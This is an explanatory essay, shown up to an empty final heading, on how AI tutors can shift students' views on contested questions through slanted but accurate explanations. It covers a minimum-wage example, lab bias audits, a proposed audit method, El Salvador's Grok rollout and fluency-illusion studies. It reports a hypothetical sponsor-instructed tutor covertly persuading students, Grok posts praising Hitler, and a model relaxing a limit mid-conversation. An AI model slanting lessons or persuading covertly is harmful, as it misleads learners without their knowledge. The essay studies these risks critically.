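# How AI tutoring can change learners' beliefs beyond the material taught

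## What it means for a tutor to change beliefs it was not asked to teach

An AI tutor is a chatbot that a person uses to learn something. It may be a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or a teaching product built on the same kind of program. A lesson's taught material is the facts, concepts and skills it is openly meant to convey. A lesson can also change opinions that nobody set out to teach. For example, someone who asks how inflation works may come away with a different view of the central bank. Such an opinion is an off-target belief, and a change in it caused by the lesson is an incidental belief change. The cases that matter most involve contested questions, on which informed people disagree, often because the answer depends on values as well as facts.

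### AI tutors and the people who use them

Developers of older tutoring software such as AutoTutor had to write all the subject knowledge and feedback rules by hand. Large language models, programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of it, removed that need. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that a single prompt is now enough to make a fluent tutor, and that products like Khanmigo, from the education charity Khan Academy, already reach millions of students.

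Turning a chatbot into a tutor can take very little change. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's study mode as guiding questions fitted to the student's aim and level. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches study mode for ChatGPT*, the mode ran at launch on system instructions, which the company gives the model before the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* described a plan to train the behaviour into the main models later. The OECD's *PISA 2025* (2026) separates educational tools from general-purpose ones because educational tools can produce lasting learning gains and general-purpose tools often do not. This distinction probably matters less for beliefs the tutor was not asked to teach, because if the same model writes the explanations in both kinds of tool, any slant it has by default may well appear in both.

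Studying with chatbots is now common. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds. *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that 46% of students in OECD countries use a chatbot at least weekly to help them learn. Only 14% never or almost never used one for any of the schoolwork purposes in the questionnaire, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*. Among Americans aged 13 to 17, 54% had used chatbots for schoolwork and 48% to research a topic, though just 10% did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *How Teens Use and View AI*).

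The use of AI that matters most here is asking for an explanation, which many university students do. In September 2026 Dartmouth (2026) polled a national sample of 1,003 US college students, and 61% said they used AI to explain difficult concepts. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, report the same share among 1,054 British undergraduates, who were asked a narrower question about preparing assessed work. In the survey's 2024 edition, the share was 36%.

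All of these are self-reports, but chat logs suggest the same. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly allowed some of 211 undergraduates to use AI while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it. The most common use was explaining concepts, at 56% of the students with access, while 29% had the chatbot draft text. OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026) reports more than 460 million US messages about classwork and homework in a peak week. The subjects include social studies, so some of these messages come close to contested questions. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet tell how much of this use is real practice and how much is looking for quick answers.

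In a survey of 5,500 Americans aged 9 to 17, nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or comfort (NPR, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026).

### A lesson on the minimum wage

A hypothetical first-year student mildly favours raising the minimum wage. On a scale from 0 (firmly against) to 100 (firmly in favour), she would put herself at 62. When her economics course reaches labour markets, she asks an AI tutor how a minimum wage affects employment.

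The tutor correctly explains the supply and demand model to her. As wages rise, employers want fewer workers and more people want work. In an imaginary town, the wage settles at $10 an hour, with 1,000 people employed. Then the law sets a minimum wage of $12. At that wage, employers want only 900 workers while 1,100 people want to work, so 100 jobs disappear and 200 people are looking for work they can't find. The explanation ends with a teenager who cannot get a first job. The student follows every step and gets full marks on the quiz. When she next thinks about whether the minimum wage should rise, she is at 47.

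Nothing in that lesson was false, but the tutor could have ended it with a different fact drawn from the same numbers. It could have said that 900 people got a 20% raise, or that workers as a group earn more, since total wages rose from 1,000 × $10 = $10,000 an hour to 900 × $12 = $10,800. It could also have added that the model assumes many employers compete for staff, and that a moderate minimum wage can raise employment where one employer dominates a town. Economists still disagree about how many jobs are lost when minimum wages rise in practice.

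Slant is a tilt towards one side of a contested question through the choice of facts, emphasis, wording or examples, even when every statement is accurate. Slant is latent if the model shows it by default and prompted if someone has instructed the model to adopt it.

Five links lie between the tutor's text and the student's new position:

1. Slant in the explanation. The text dwells on the 100 lost jobs and passes over the 900 raises.
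2. A feeling of understanding. The steps are easy to take in (psychologists call this ease fluency), and she feels that she now knows how minimum wages work.
3. Acceptance as true. She moves from "this happens in the model" to "this would happen where I live".
4. A changed attitude. She no longer thinks the minimum wage should rise.
5. Persistence. A month later, with the exam behind her, she still thinks so.

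Any of these steps can fail. She might notice the slant, follow the argument easily without believing any of it, or drift back to 62 within the week. The order of the steps is also a hypothesis. Perhaps one new fact changed her mind immediately, and the smoothness of the explanation had no effect.

### Beliefs and attitudes

A learner who thinks a higher minimum wage would eliminate jobs in her town holds a belief, which describes how things are and is true or false. If she also thinks the minimum wage should not rise, that is an attitude, meaning an evaluation for or against something. The term "off-target belief" covers both, but either can change without the other.

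The psychologist Martin Fishbein proposed a simple model in which an attitude is a sum over beliefs. Each belief contributes its strength (how likely the person thinks it is) multiplied by how good or bad the person finds the thing in question:

attitude = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + …

Suppose the student is 90% sure that a higher minimum wage would raise the pay of poor workers, which she values at +3, and 30% sure that many people would lose their jobs because of it, which she values at −4. Her attitude is 0.9 × 3 + 0.3 × (−4) = +1.5, mildly in favour. If the lesson raises the 30% to 70%, her attitude becomes 2.7 − 2.8 = −0.1, slightly against, even though her values haven't changed.

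The lesson could instead leave the 30% unchanged but, by discussing only jobs, make job loss feel worse, so that its value drops from −4 to −7. The sum then falls to 2.7 − 2.1 = +0.6, which means she is still in favour, but less strongly. This is a belief shift, a change in how strongly she holds a view, whereas crossing to the opposite side is a belief switch. Nobody does this arithmetic in their head, but a researcher who asked her only how likely job losses are would detect a change in the 30% and miss a change in how bad job loss feels to her.

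### Four things that look similar

A factual error is the easiest to distinguish. If the tutor had told the student that every minimum wage increase on record has cut employment, she would have learned something false, and anyone checking the facts could find the error. A slanted explanation can pass the same check. Some cases fall between the two. The OECD says AI systems have been known to "present disputed claims as settled facts", and such a statement may be wrong only in how confidently it is made.

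In overt persuasion, the AI argues openly for a position, as when a student asks for the best case against a higher minimum wage. She knows she is reading an argument for one side and can discount it, as people do with a salesman. This awareness that someone is trying to change one's mind, and the caution it brings, is called persuasion knowledge. A lesson on supply and demand gives her little reason for such caution.

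Covert persuasion is deliberately arguing for a position without telling the user. For example, a restaurant chain might sponsor a free homework tutor and instruct it to play up job losses. The text a student sees, and its effect on her, could be identical to those of an accidentally slanted lesson. But the change in her beliefs would not be incidental, because the company intended it. The student cannot see that intent, and an investigator would have to look for it in the tutor's instructions and the company's records.

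A reasonable inference from new facts is much harder to exclude. Suppose the student had favoured a higher minimum wage only because she assumed it could never eliminate a job. She learns how it might, and changes her mind. Education should do this, yet the change fits the definition of an incidental one because the lesson caused it and nobody set out to teach it. She can say which fact changed her mind, and if it is a good enough reason, she should still hold the new view after hearing about the 900 raises. She might not if her view rests on what the lesson emphasised or how easy the explanation was to follow. The before-and-after scores are 62 and 47 in both cases. So a measured shift does not by itself show a fault in the tutor, and measurement alone will not settle which shifts are acceptable.

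### How large is a shift?

One student's move from 62 to 47 is weak evidence that the lesson changed the student's belief, since people give different answers on different days. Researchers therefore compare groups. For example, some students might get the minimum wage lesson while others, chosen at random, get one on photosynthesis. Afterwards, all of them rate whether the minimum wage should rise, and the average is 53 in the minimum wage group and 58 in the photosynthesis group.

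The size of a 5-point difference depends on how much students differ from each other anyway, which the standard deviation measures. The effect size, d, is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 25, d is 5 / 25 = 0.2. If the students had agreed more closely and the standard deviation were 10, the same 5 points would give d = 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the answers follow a bell curve, d = 0.2 means the average student in the minimum wage group is less keen on a rise than about 58% of the photosynthesis group.

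Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. With the same bell curve and a standard deviation of 25, a 5-step fall in the average lowers the share of students above the midpoint of 50 (those in favour) from about 63% to about 55%, or 8 percentage points. Some researchers also call one step on a 0-to-100 scale a percentage point, which can be confusing because the same change could then be reported as either 5 or 8 points.

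Contractor and Reyes report their result in both percentage points and standard deviations. On a test straight afterwards, students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than those without it, who averaged 56.3%. The test had five questions, so the gain was about one extra right answer for every three students. A week later the gap was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations. The gain had nearly halved in points but shrunk by only a quarter in standard deviations, because scores on the second test were less spread out.

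### Evidence from neighbouring settings

Those are gains in knowledge, which is mostly what researchers on AI tutoring measure when they measure learners at all. Adak and colleagues coded about 88 studies of AI tutors for seven elements, such as whether the tutor keeps track of what the learner knows. Only 34 of the studies included a learning or task outcome, and none of the seven elements concerns the learner's opinions. The trial by Contractor and Reyes, for example, covered blockchain, carbon capture and gene editing, which are all subjects of policy disputes. A student who spent 35 minutes on carbon capture may well have left with a new view on whether governments should subsidise it, but the trial's main outcomes, test scores and essay grades, cannot show that.

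Most of the evidence on beliefs a tutor was not asked to teach comes from research on related subjects. In some experiments, people read AI-written text, such as history summaries, which is like a lesson without the back-and-forth. In others, chatbots argued with people about politics, openly or covertly. Psychologists have also studied how the ease of following a lecture or text affects how much people feel they have learned, and how repeating a statement makes it seem truer, often using trivia that nobody has a stake in.

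None of these settings is tutoring, and it is not always clear whether their results overstate or understate a tutor's effect on beliefs. An experiment in open persuasion may overstate it, because the chatbot is instructed to change minds and spends the whole conversation trying to. It may also understate it, because participants can see that they are in an argument, while the student with the supply and demand question thinks she is doing her homework.

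## How slant enters a tutor's explanations and how it can be audited

Slant in the tutor's text is the first of the five links between a lesson and a changed opinion, and a text can be slanted without containing any false statements.

### One set of facts, two lessons

Imagine a city with 10,000 rented flats that caps yearly rent increases at 3%. Five years later, owners have sold 800 of the flats to people who live in them, and 9,200 are still rented out. Tenants in capped flats pay $200 a month less than tenants of similar flats in the next town, which has no cap. People who move to the city now search for four months before they find a flat, up from two. A student asks an AI tutor what rent control does, and the tutor answers:

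> Rent control is a price ceiling, and when a government holds a price down, supply shrinks. In this city, 800 flats vanished from the rental market in five years, and newcomers now search for four months instead of two. It is like bread under price controls, which is cheap for those who arrive before the shelf is empty. Some existing tenants do pay less.

It could also have answered:

> Rent stabilisation protects tenants from sudden increases that might force them out of their homes. In this city, households in capped flats pay $200 a month less than similar households in the next town, and 9,200 of the 10,000 flats are still rented out. Like a fixed-rate mortgage, it lets people plan ahead because their housing costs cannot jump. Newcomers do have to search for longer.

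A teacher would probably give either passage full marks as an exam answer. The figures 800 and 9,200 express the same fact. The anti-cap passage leaves out how much tenants save, and the pro-cap passage leaves out that search times doubled. Each puts the awkward point in a short last sentence, where it seems like an afterthought. "Vanished" makes a sale to a family sound like a demolition, and "stabilisation" is the word supporters of a cap would choose. One passage explains why landlords leave the market but not why tenants want a cap, and the other does the reverse. The analogies are probably the hardest part to catch, because fact-checkers look for false statements and an analogy isn't quite a statement. One implies an empty shelf when the shelf would be 92% full, and the other implies a fixed rent when the rent can rise 3% a year.

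OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) calls much of this "asymmetric coverage", which means stressing one legitimate perspective or omitting others when the user has not requested a one-sided explanation. The anti-cap passage would have been a fair answer if the student had asked for the case against rent control.

### Where the slant comes from

A model's slant can come from its training text. If most online writing about rent control repeats the textbook case against it, the model's default explanation may well do the same, even if no one intended it.

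Developers then train the model further by rewarding answers that human raters prefer or that fit written principles. The raters' tastes and the developer's intentions can both influence the model's answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that the company has rewarded in training, including answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. A company could presumably use the same technique to make its model favor one side.

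The developer of a tutoring product writes a system prompt, like the instructions behind ChatGPT's study mode at launch. Students normally don't see it. In the system prompt for its own app, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information and use neutral terms, and the company found that such prompts can make a substantial difference. But businesses that build on Claude through the developer interface don't have to follow that standard, and can configure the model to reflect their own values within Anthropic's usage policy. So a good score for Anthropic's app doesn't automatically apply to a homework tutor built on the same model.

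Schools and teachers may give the tutor curriculum documents, and a chapter that gives only the landlords' reasons will tend to produce a lesson with the same omission. A tutor that searches the web can also pick up the slant of the pages it finds.

Slant from training counts as latent, even if the developer intended it, and slant from the system prompt counts as prompted. Slant from a supplied textbook falls between the two, because nobody told the model to slant its answers, yet the slant disappears when the textbook is removed. Asking the same model the same questions with and without the prompt and the documents separates these sources. The company that runs the tutor can do this easily, but outsiders usually can't, because they see only the finished product.

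### What audits of model output have found

Asking a model for its political opinions reveals little about how it would explain rents. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues, 2025) instead examined the choices six models made in 30 everyday tasks, such as picking a flight, listing famous swimmers and summarising a news article. Each model did each task 100 times, in a new chat each time, and 100 Americans did the same tasks. The instructions did not say which values should guide the choices.

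The models differed significantly from one another on 27 of the 30 tasks, and all six differed from the people on 21. The task closest to teaching was to divide a maths class into study groups, given the students' test scores. The people and GPT-4o often spread the strong students across groups, while the other five models separated students by apparent ability. Educators have argued about ability grouping for generations, so a teacher who only wanted a list of groups would have received one side's answer.

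With 100 runs per model, even a fairly small difference can be statistically significant, so the 27 tasks show that models often differ but not by how much. The 100 Americans are a comparison group, not a standard of fairness. The main data are from August and September 2024, and newer models have since replaced all six.

In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) looked at views on teaching itself, in one model, GPT-5.1. A panel of 23 experts rated 48 principles for AI in education. For each principle, Autenrieth wrote one scenario that follows it, one that is neutral and one that contradicts it, which makes 144 scenarios. He then asked GPT-5.1 which of two scenarios it preferred, ten times for each of the 10,296 possible pairs. To check whether the answers hung together, he assumed that each scenario has an average appeal μ and a spread σ, so that the chance of choosing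 x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x has an appeal of 0.8, y has 0.2 and the square root comes to 0.6, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. Fitted this way, the formula predicted the preferred option in about 93% of pairs. Circular preferences (x over y, y over z, but z over x) almost never occurred.

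GPT-5.1 largely agreed with the experts where they agreed with each other, and departed from them on questions that divided them. For example, it favoured emotional responsiveness. Of 17 experts who considered how AI should handle a stressed student, one wanted it to give emotional support directly, eight wanted it to refer the student to a person, and eight thought both were important depending on the context. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, since any firm position on a question that splits experts will disagree with many of them. GPT-5.1 also rejected false balance, meaning equal weight for two sides that don't deserve it. Rejecting it is good teaching when the question is whether vaccines cause autism, but it would slant a lesson on rent control if the model treated a contested question as settled.

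Autenrieth allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer, and this kind of forced choice may reveal little about how a model behaves in an open-ended lesson. The research studio Convovo also forced a choice in an October 2026 audit, which asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 US races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok named the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT named the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report.

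The other audit let the models write freely. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes how six models produced just over 148,000 texts, covering 77 kinds of writing task and 107 Swedish political issues. The researchers classified each text as neutral, for or against, and compared the results with the positions of Sweden's parties. GPT's texts were mostly neutral and balanced, and only Grok stood out, on migration, crime and gender.

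GPT looks strongly partisan in Convovo's audit and neutral in the Swedish one. The audits covered different countries and perhaps different model versions, but I suspect the results differ because Convovo's question ruled out a balanced answer. A request for an explanation leaves room for one, so the Swedish audit is the better guide to tutoring. OpenAI objected that Convovo had used the developer interface, which does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. That is a reasonable defence of ChatGPT, but a weaker one for tutors that other companies build through that interface.

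Products made for schools have had a less formal check. Common Sense Media (2025), a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families and schools, assessed four AI assistants for teachers: Google Classroom's Gemini assistant, Khanmigo's teacher assistant, Curipod and MagicSchool. It rated the category "Moderate Risk" and called the tools "invisible influencers" because they can shape what students learn without teachers or students realising it. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* reports that the tools could present one-sided viewpoints as fact in testing, which shows that the problem occurs but not how often. The organisation advises teachers to upload their existing curriculum and to review everything before using it. Uploading the curriculum should keep lessons coherent, but it also passes on any slant the curriculum has. Advice to review everything works less well for an AI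 tutor, because the student is usually the first person to read the explanation.

### How AI laboratories score even-handedness

OpenAI's test of political bias has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. Another model scores each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), looking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, whose worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. Neutral questions produced little or no bias, while emotionally charged liberal questions produced the most.

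OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 1,000 touched on a political question, up to a tenth of those responses could be biased. An economics tutor would touch on such questions far more often.

Anthropic's test uses pairs of requests from opposing political sides, such as one in favour of Democratic healthcare policy and one in favour of Republican healthcare policy. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and include requests for essays, stories, jokes and analysis. A grading model checks whether both answers in a pair show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence, and the even-handedness score is the percentage of pairs that pass. The grader also records how often answers acknowledge opposing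 views and how often the tested model refuses. In November 2025, the even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

Scores have risen since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, reports 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Most of the gain came from funny stories with a political point and from requests to persuade the user. In October, Anthropic reported 99% for its Claude 5.5 models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). That site, which is machine-run, also tried 36 mirrored pairs of its own with a judge from outside Anthropic. Two of the Claude models passed on 34 to 36 of them. This evidence is encouraging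 but weak, because 34 passes out of 36 are compatible with a true rate from about 82% to 98%.

I don't think a score of 99% shows much about tutoring. It mostly shows that a model will help either side equally well when the user picks one, and a student who asks what rent control does hasn't picked one. A model could write equally good essays for landlords and tenants on request and still give the anti-cap lesson by default. That may be why Grok could score 96% on Anthropic's test and stand out in Sweden, although the versions may differ. The few failures could also all favour the same party, since the percentage doesn't show which side they favour. Anthropic notes that its evaluation covers single answers to short prompts, mostly about US politics, and that other measures might give quite different results.

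An audit also depends on its grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness judgements, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise, but the models may agree simply because they share a blind spot. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows that the disagreements matter for tutoring. Claude, as grader, failed some pairs in which both sides got helpful answers but one answer was notably clearer and more persuasive. The two rent control lessons differ in this way.

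### An audit of a tutor, step by step

An audit for slant in tutoring has to resemble tutoring. The auditor could start with contested questions that are close to the syllabus but outside its goals, such as rent control in a unit on price ceilings. For each question, people from both sides list the facts and reasons that a fair lesson should contain. The lists help catch omissions, which someone who reads only the finished lesson can easily miss.

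The auditor next tests the tutor with simulated students. Anthropic already uses this technique in its safety tests, where experts specify a persona, its objectives and its tactics, and a Claude model plays the user. Here, a model would play three students of the same age and ability. One mentions that her family struggles with rent, one that her aunt rents out a flat, and one says nothing about herself. The first two ask mirrored questions, one about whether a rent cap helps people like her family and the other about whether it hurts people like her aunt. Each lesson should run for perhaps ten exchanges, because slant can build up through follow-up questions and examples. Anthropic's reviewers noticed in safety testing that Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in a conversation, which a test with single questions would miss. The auditor repeats every lesson many times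 because answers vary from run to run.

The auditor then removes the student's hints about her family from the transcripts. Raters from the left, the centre and the right read each lesson without knowing which model or system prompt produced it, and rate it from −2 (leans clearly against rent control) to +2 (leans clearly in favour).

Before using the ratings, the auditor checks whether raters within each group agree. Raw agreement can mislead because raters will sometimes agree by chance. Suppose two raters each label 80 of 100 lessons "balanced" and the other 20 "leaning", and they agree on 86. By chance alone they would agree on about 68, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A common measure called Cohen's kappa divides their agreement above chance by the maximum possible above chance: (0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.56, which is only moderate. Disagreement between political groups, unlike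 disagreement within them, may show that a lesson looks fair from one side only.

Imagine that the ratings average out like this:

| Simulated student | Left raters | Centre raters | Right raters | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family struggles with rent | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Aunt rents out a flat | −1.5 | −1.2 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| No hint | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

The slant score is the average of the scores for the two mirrored students' lessons, (0.4 + (−1.2)) / 2 = −0.4. The tutor leans against rent control, and even the right-leaning raters saw that lean. The lesson for the student who gave no hint scored similarly, at −0.5.

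Half the gap between the mirrored students' scores measures how far the tutor shifts its explanation towards what each student seems to want. Here it is (0.4 − (−1.2)) / 2 = 0.8. An auditor should report both this number and the slant score, because a tutor that scored +0.8 with one student and −0.8 with the other would have a slant score of zero even though both lessons were slanted.

To find the source of the slant, the auditor repeats everything without the product's system prompt. Suppose the slant score is now −0.1. With 100 lessons per row and a standard deviation of 1, each slant score has a margin of error of about ±0.14, so the model alone shows no clear latent slant on this question. The system prompt accounts for the other −0.3, with a margin of about ±0.2. When combining topics, the auditor should also report the average absolute score, because the scores of a tutor that leans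 left on rents and right on crime could average to zero.

An audit can't show that a learner's beliefs change, because it involves no learners and any of the later steps between a slanted explanation and a changed belief can fail. A score of zero doesn't rule out a change either, because a balanced lesson can still give a student a fact that changes her mind. To find out, researchers need trials with people, like the later experiments in which participants read history summaries by GPT-4o. An audit can help them choose which lessons to test this way.

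### Grok in El Salvador's public schools

Human teachers have different slants and a child learns from many of them, but if one model explains everything, any slant it has reaches every classroom. El Salvador announced a plan close to this in late 2025. Newsday reported that President Nayib Bukele and Elon Musk's company xAI planned to bring Grok to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million students. The announcement, quoted in AI Spectrum India's *El Salvador and xAI launch first nationwide AI powered education system*, promised a tutor aligned with the curriculum, and frameworks for governance, auditing and safety.

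The programme is so far smaller than that, and Grok is only part of it. Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026) reports that the reform began in ten schools in 2024 and has a target of about 500,000 students. In September 2026, Bukele said the programme had reached more than 1,000 schools and would reach every public school within 18 months (Minero, *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*, 2026). The tutor sets exercises, answers questions, repeats explanations and adapts to the student's level. El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026) names Grok, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs as partners in developing the tools.

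The sponsors cite test results from June 2026, when 1,198 students at 171 pilot schools took PISA for Schools, a version of the OECD's test for individual schools. Their results were comparable with the German and Swedish averages. Bukele calls these schools a "proof of concept", according to El Salvador in English's *El Salvador Expands AI Education Program to More Than 1,000 Schools* (2026). He has also said that the AI tutors alone do not explain the results, since the reform included teacher training, materials and better connectivity. The World Bank, which supports the reform, cautioned that the results describe those schools and not the whole country. They are even weaker evidence about Grok, because the reform was under way before the xAI agreement. Tests of reading, mathematics and science also would not detect a change in students' political views.

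Critics have mostly raised concerns other than slant. In Diario Co Latino's *La tecnología, por sí sola, no está resolviendo los problemas educativos* (2026), the teachers' group Bases Magisteriales argues that technology alone is not solving education's problems and complains that the state had handed back only 140 of 1,004 schools under reconstruction. In Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026), a doctors' union official called El Salvador a "testing lab", but he was talking about a government health app with an AI assistant. More relevant to slant, Newsday recalled that earlier in 2025 Grok had produced posts praising Adolf Hitler, which xAI said it was removing.

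Grok's deviations on Swedish migration and crime policy don't show how it would teach in Spanish from a Salvadoran curriculum. An audit in El Salvador would need questions that are contested locally, such as the state of exception in force since 2022, which supporters praise for its quick results on security and critics condemn over alleged human rights violations. The government is a party to that dispute and also runs the schools, so an auditor would want to see the system prompts and curriculum documents. The auditor would first have to find out which supplier's model writes which lessons.

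## Why a clear explanation feels like learning

The student who asked about the minimum wage followed every step of the tutor's explanation, and she could easily take that as proof that she knows the subject. This feeling of understanding is the second link between a slanted lesson and a changed opinion. Chatbots are well suited to producing this feeling because they answer immediately, in tidy paragraphs, at whatever level the student asks for.

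### How ease turns into confidence

A judgement of learning is a learner's own estimate of how much she has learned. Researchers usually ask for it as a predicted score on a test she is about to take. She can't look into her memory and count what is there, so she has to go by clues, and one of them is fluency, the ease with which she took the material in. If she treats that ease as a sign that she has learned, she has a fluency illusion. It develops in four steps:

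1. The explanation is easy to follow, because the tutor has chosen the example, put the steps in order and done the arithmetic.
2. She uses the ease as a clue to how much she has learned.
3. Her judgement of learning rises, although the tutor did much of the work and won't be there in the exam.
4. She checks less. She skips the practice question and doesn't look for a second source.

Ease is often a good clue to learning, since people do find familiar material easier, but it misleads when it comes from the presentation. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual Fluency Affects Judgments of Learning Non-analytically and Analytically*, distinguish two ways such ease could raise a judgement of learning. Learners may respond directly to the feeling of ease, or they may reason from a belief that things which are easy to read are easy to remember. Some kinds of ease seem not to raise judgements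 in either way. In *Finding the limits of the metacognitive illusion*, 100 people learned Swahili words and saw the correct answers in larger or smaller type. Type size had no significant effect on their judgements or their memory, and overall they underestimated how well they would do.

Calibration error measures how far off a prediction is:

calibration error = predicted score − actual score

Suppose the student predicts 80% on a quiz about minimum wages and scores 60%. Her calibration error is +20 points, so she is overconfident. That alone doesn't show a fluency illusion, because she may overrate herself in every subject. Researchers therefore give other students the same content in a clumsier form. If those students predict 65% on average and also score 60%, their error is +5, and the smooth version has raised confidence by 15 points without teaching more. If students with the smooth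 version had averaged 75% on the quiz, their error would also be +5, and their extra confidence would be justified.

### Smooth and halting lecturers

In 2013 Shana Carpenter, Miko Wilford and colleagues published *Appearances can be deceiving*, which reports the experiment that most later researchers have followed. Students watched one of two videos of the same instructor giving the same short lecture. In one she stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke clearly. In the other she hunched over a podium, stared at her notes and paused awkwardly. Students who saw the smooth version predicted they would remember more than the other group predicted, but both groups remembered about the same amount.

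Witherby and Carpenter (2022), in *The Impact of Lecture Fluency and Technology Fluency on Students' Online Learning*, list replications with longer lectures, other topics, other instructors and delayed tests. In one of these, students who saw the smooth version of a 31-minute lecture thought they had learned more, but they scored no better, whether they took the test immediately or a day later. In *Effects of lecture fluency and instructor experience on students' judgments of learning* (2020), researchers also told students beforehand whether the instructor was experienced. This had no significant effect, while smooth delivery again raised judgements of learning but not test scores.

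Other results are weaker. Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors*, showed students a 22-minute lecture and tested them immediately, after ten minutes or after a day. Overall, students who saw the smoothly delivered version did not predict higher scores. Smooth delivery made students more likely to be overconfident only in the experiment with the one-day delay, and only if they based their prediction on the instructor.

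Witherby and Carpenter's own two experiments come closer to studying with a chatbot, because the students watched at home and never saw the instructor. She explained signal detection theory, which describes how people such as radiologists tell a real signal from noise. Students heard either a confident version or one with "ums" and stumbles. In the first experiment, with 112 students, those who heard the confident version rated their learning higher, at 2.67 out of 5 compared with 2.20 (d = 0.52). The second, with 214 students, found a similar gap. But the two groups' predictions of their test scores did not differ significantly in either experiment. About a quarter to a third of the students said they had relied strongly on the instructor for that prediction, and more said they had relied on the material or their own ability.

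So the illusion may depend on what students are asked. A student asked "How well have you learned this?" can answer from a general impression, while one asked to predict a score has to think about the test. A student deciding whether to stop studying with an AI tutor is probably answering the vaguer question.

There is less evidence that confidence leads students to check their understanding less. In a second experiment in the 2013 paper, students received a script of the lecture to study afterwards, and those who had seen the smooth lecturer did not study it for significantly less time than the other students. The Psychonomic Society's *Avoiding illusions of learning* describes a study in which smooth delivery did not change the quantity or quality of students' notes. These results don't support the link, but they don't rule it out either, because students have more chances to stop studying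 early outside an experiment.

### When the smooth lecture also teaches more

Wilford later got a different result with other colleagues. Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020), in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*, found that smooth lecturing increased both how much students learned and how much they thought they had learned. If so, students who feel they have learned more from a smooth lecture are at least partly right.

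A second experiment supports them on learning but not on confidence. LaPaglia, Miller and Protexter (2022), in *Gender Bias Interacts With Instructor Disfluency to Negatively Affect Student Evaluations*, showed 72 students a six-minute video about cocoa production. Half heard a clear, even voice, while the other half heard a speaker who coughed into the microphone, skipped slides and went back to them, and sometimes talked too fast. Students who heard the clear voice averaged 7.42 out of 10 on a quiz, compared with 6.47 for the rest, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The two groups predicted nearly the same scores.

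Predicted and actual scores from these experiments give the following calibration errors:

| Experiment | Delivery | Predicted (%) | Scored (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaPaglia and colleagues | Smooth | 74 | 74.2 | −0.2 |
| | Halting | 70 | 64.7 | +5.3 |
| Witherby and Carpenter, first | Smooth | 53.3 | 60.6 | −7.3 |
| | Halting | 47.9 | 54.4 | −6.5 |
| Witherby and Carpenter, second | Smooth | 54.3 | 55.8 | −1.5 |
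| | Halting | 52.5 | 54.9 | −2.4 |

None of the smooth lectures left students overconfident on average. The only overconfident group heard the halting lecture about cocoa, apparently because they learned less from it without noticing.

LaPaglia and colleagues attribute the difference from the 2013 result to the kind of clumsiness. A slouching lecturer still gets the words across, while coughs and skipped slides interrupt the message. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because Witherby and Carpenter also made only the voice halting and found no significant loss of learning. Chance may also have played a part, since only 36 students heard each kind of delivery.

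A smooth lecture may also help in ways that a single test doesn't measure. In the 2020 experiments, students who saw one were more interested in the subject and more willing to attend class. So if an AI tutor's clear explanation leaves a student confident, that alone is no reason to distrust it, because her confidence may come from having learned something.

### Zippers, bicycles and supply curves

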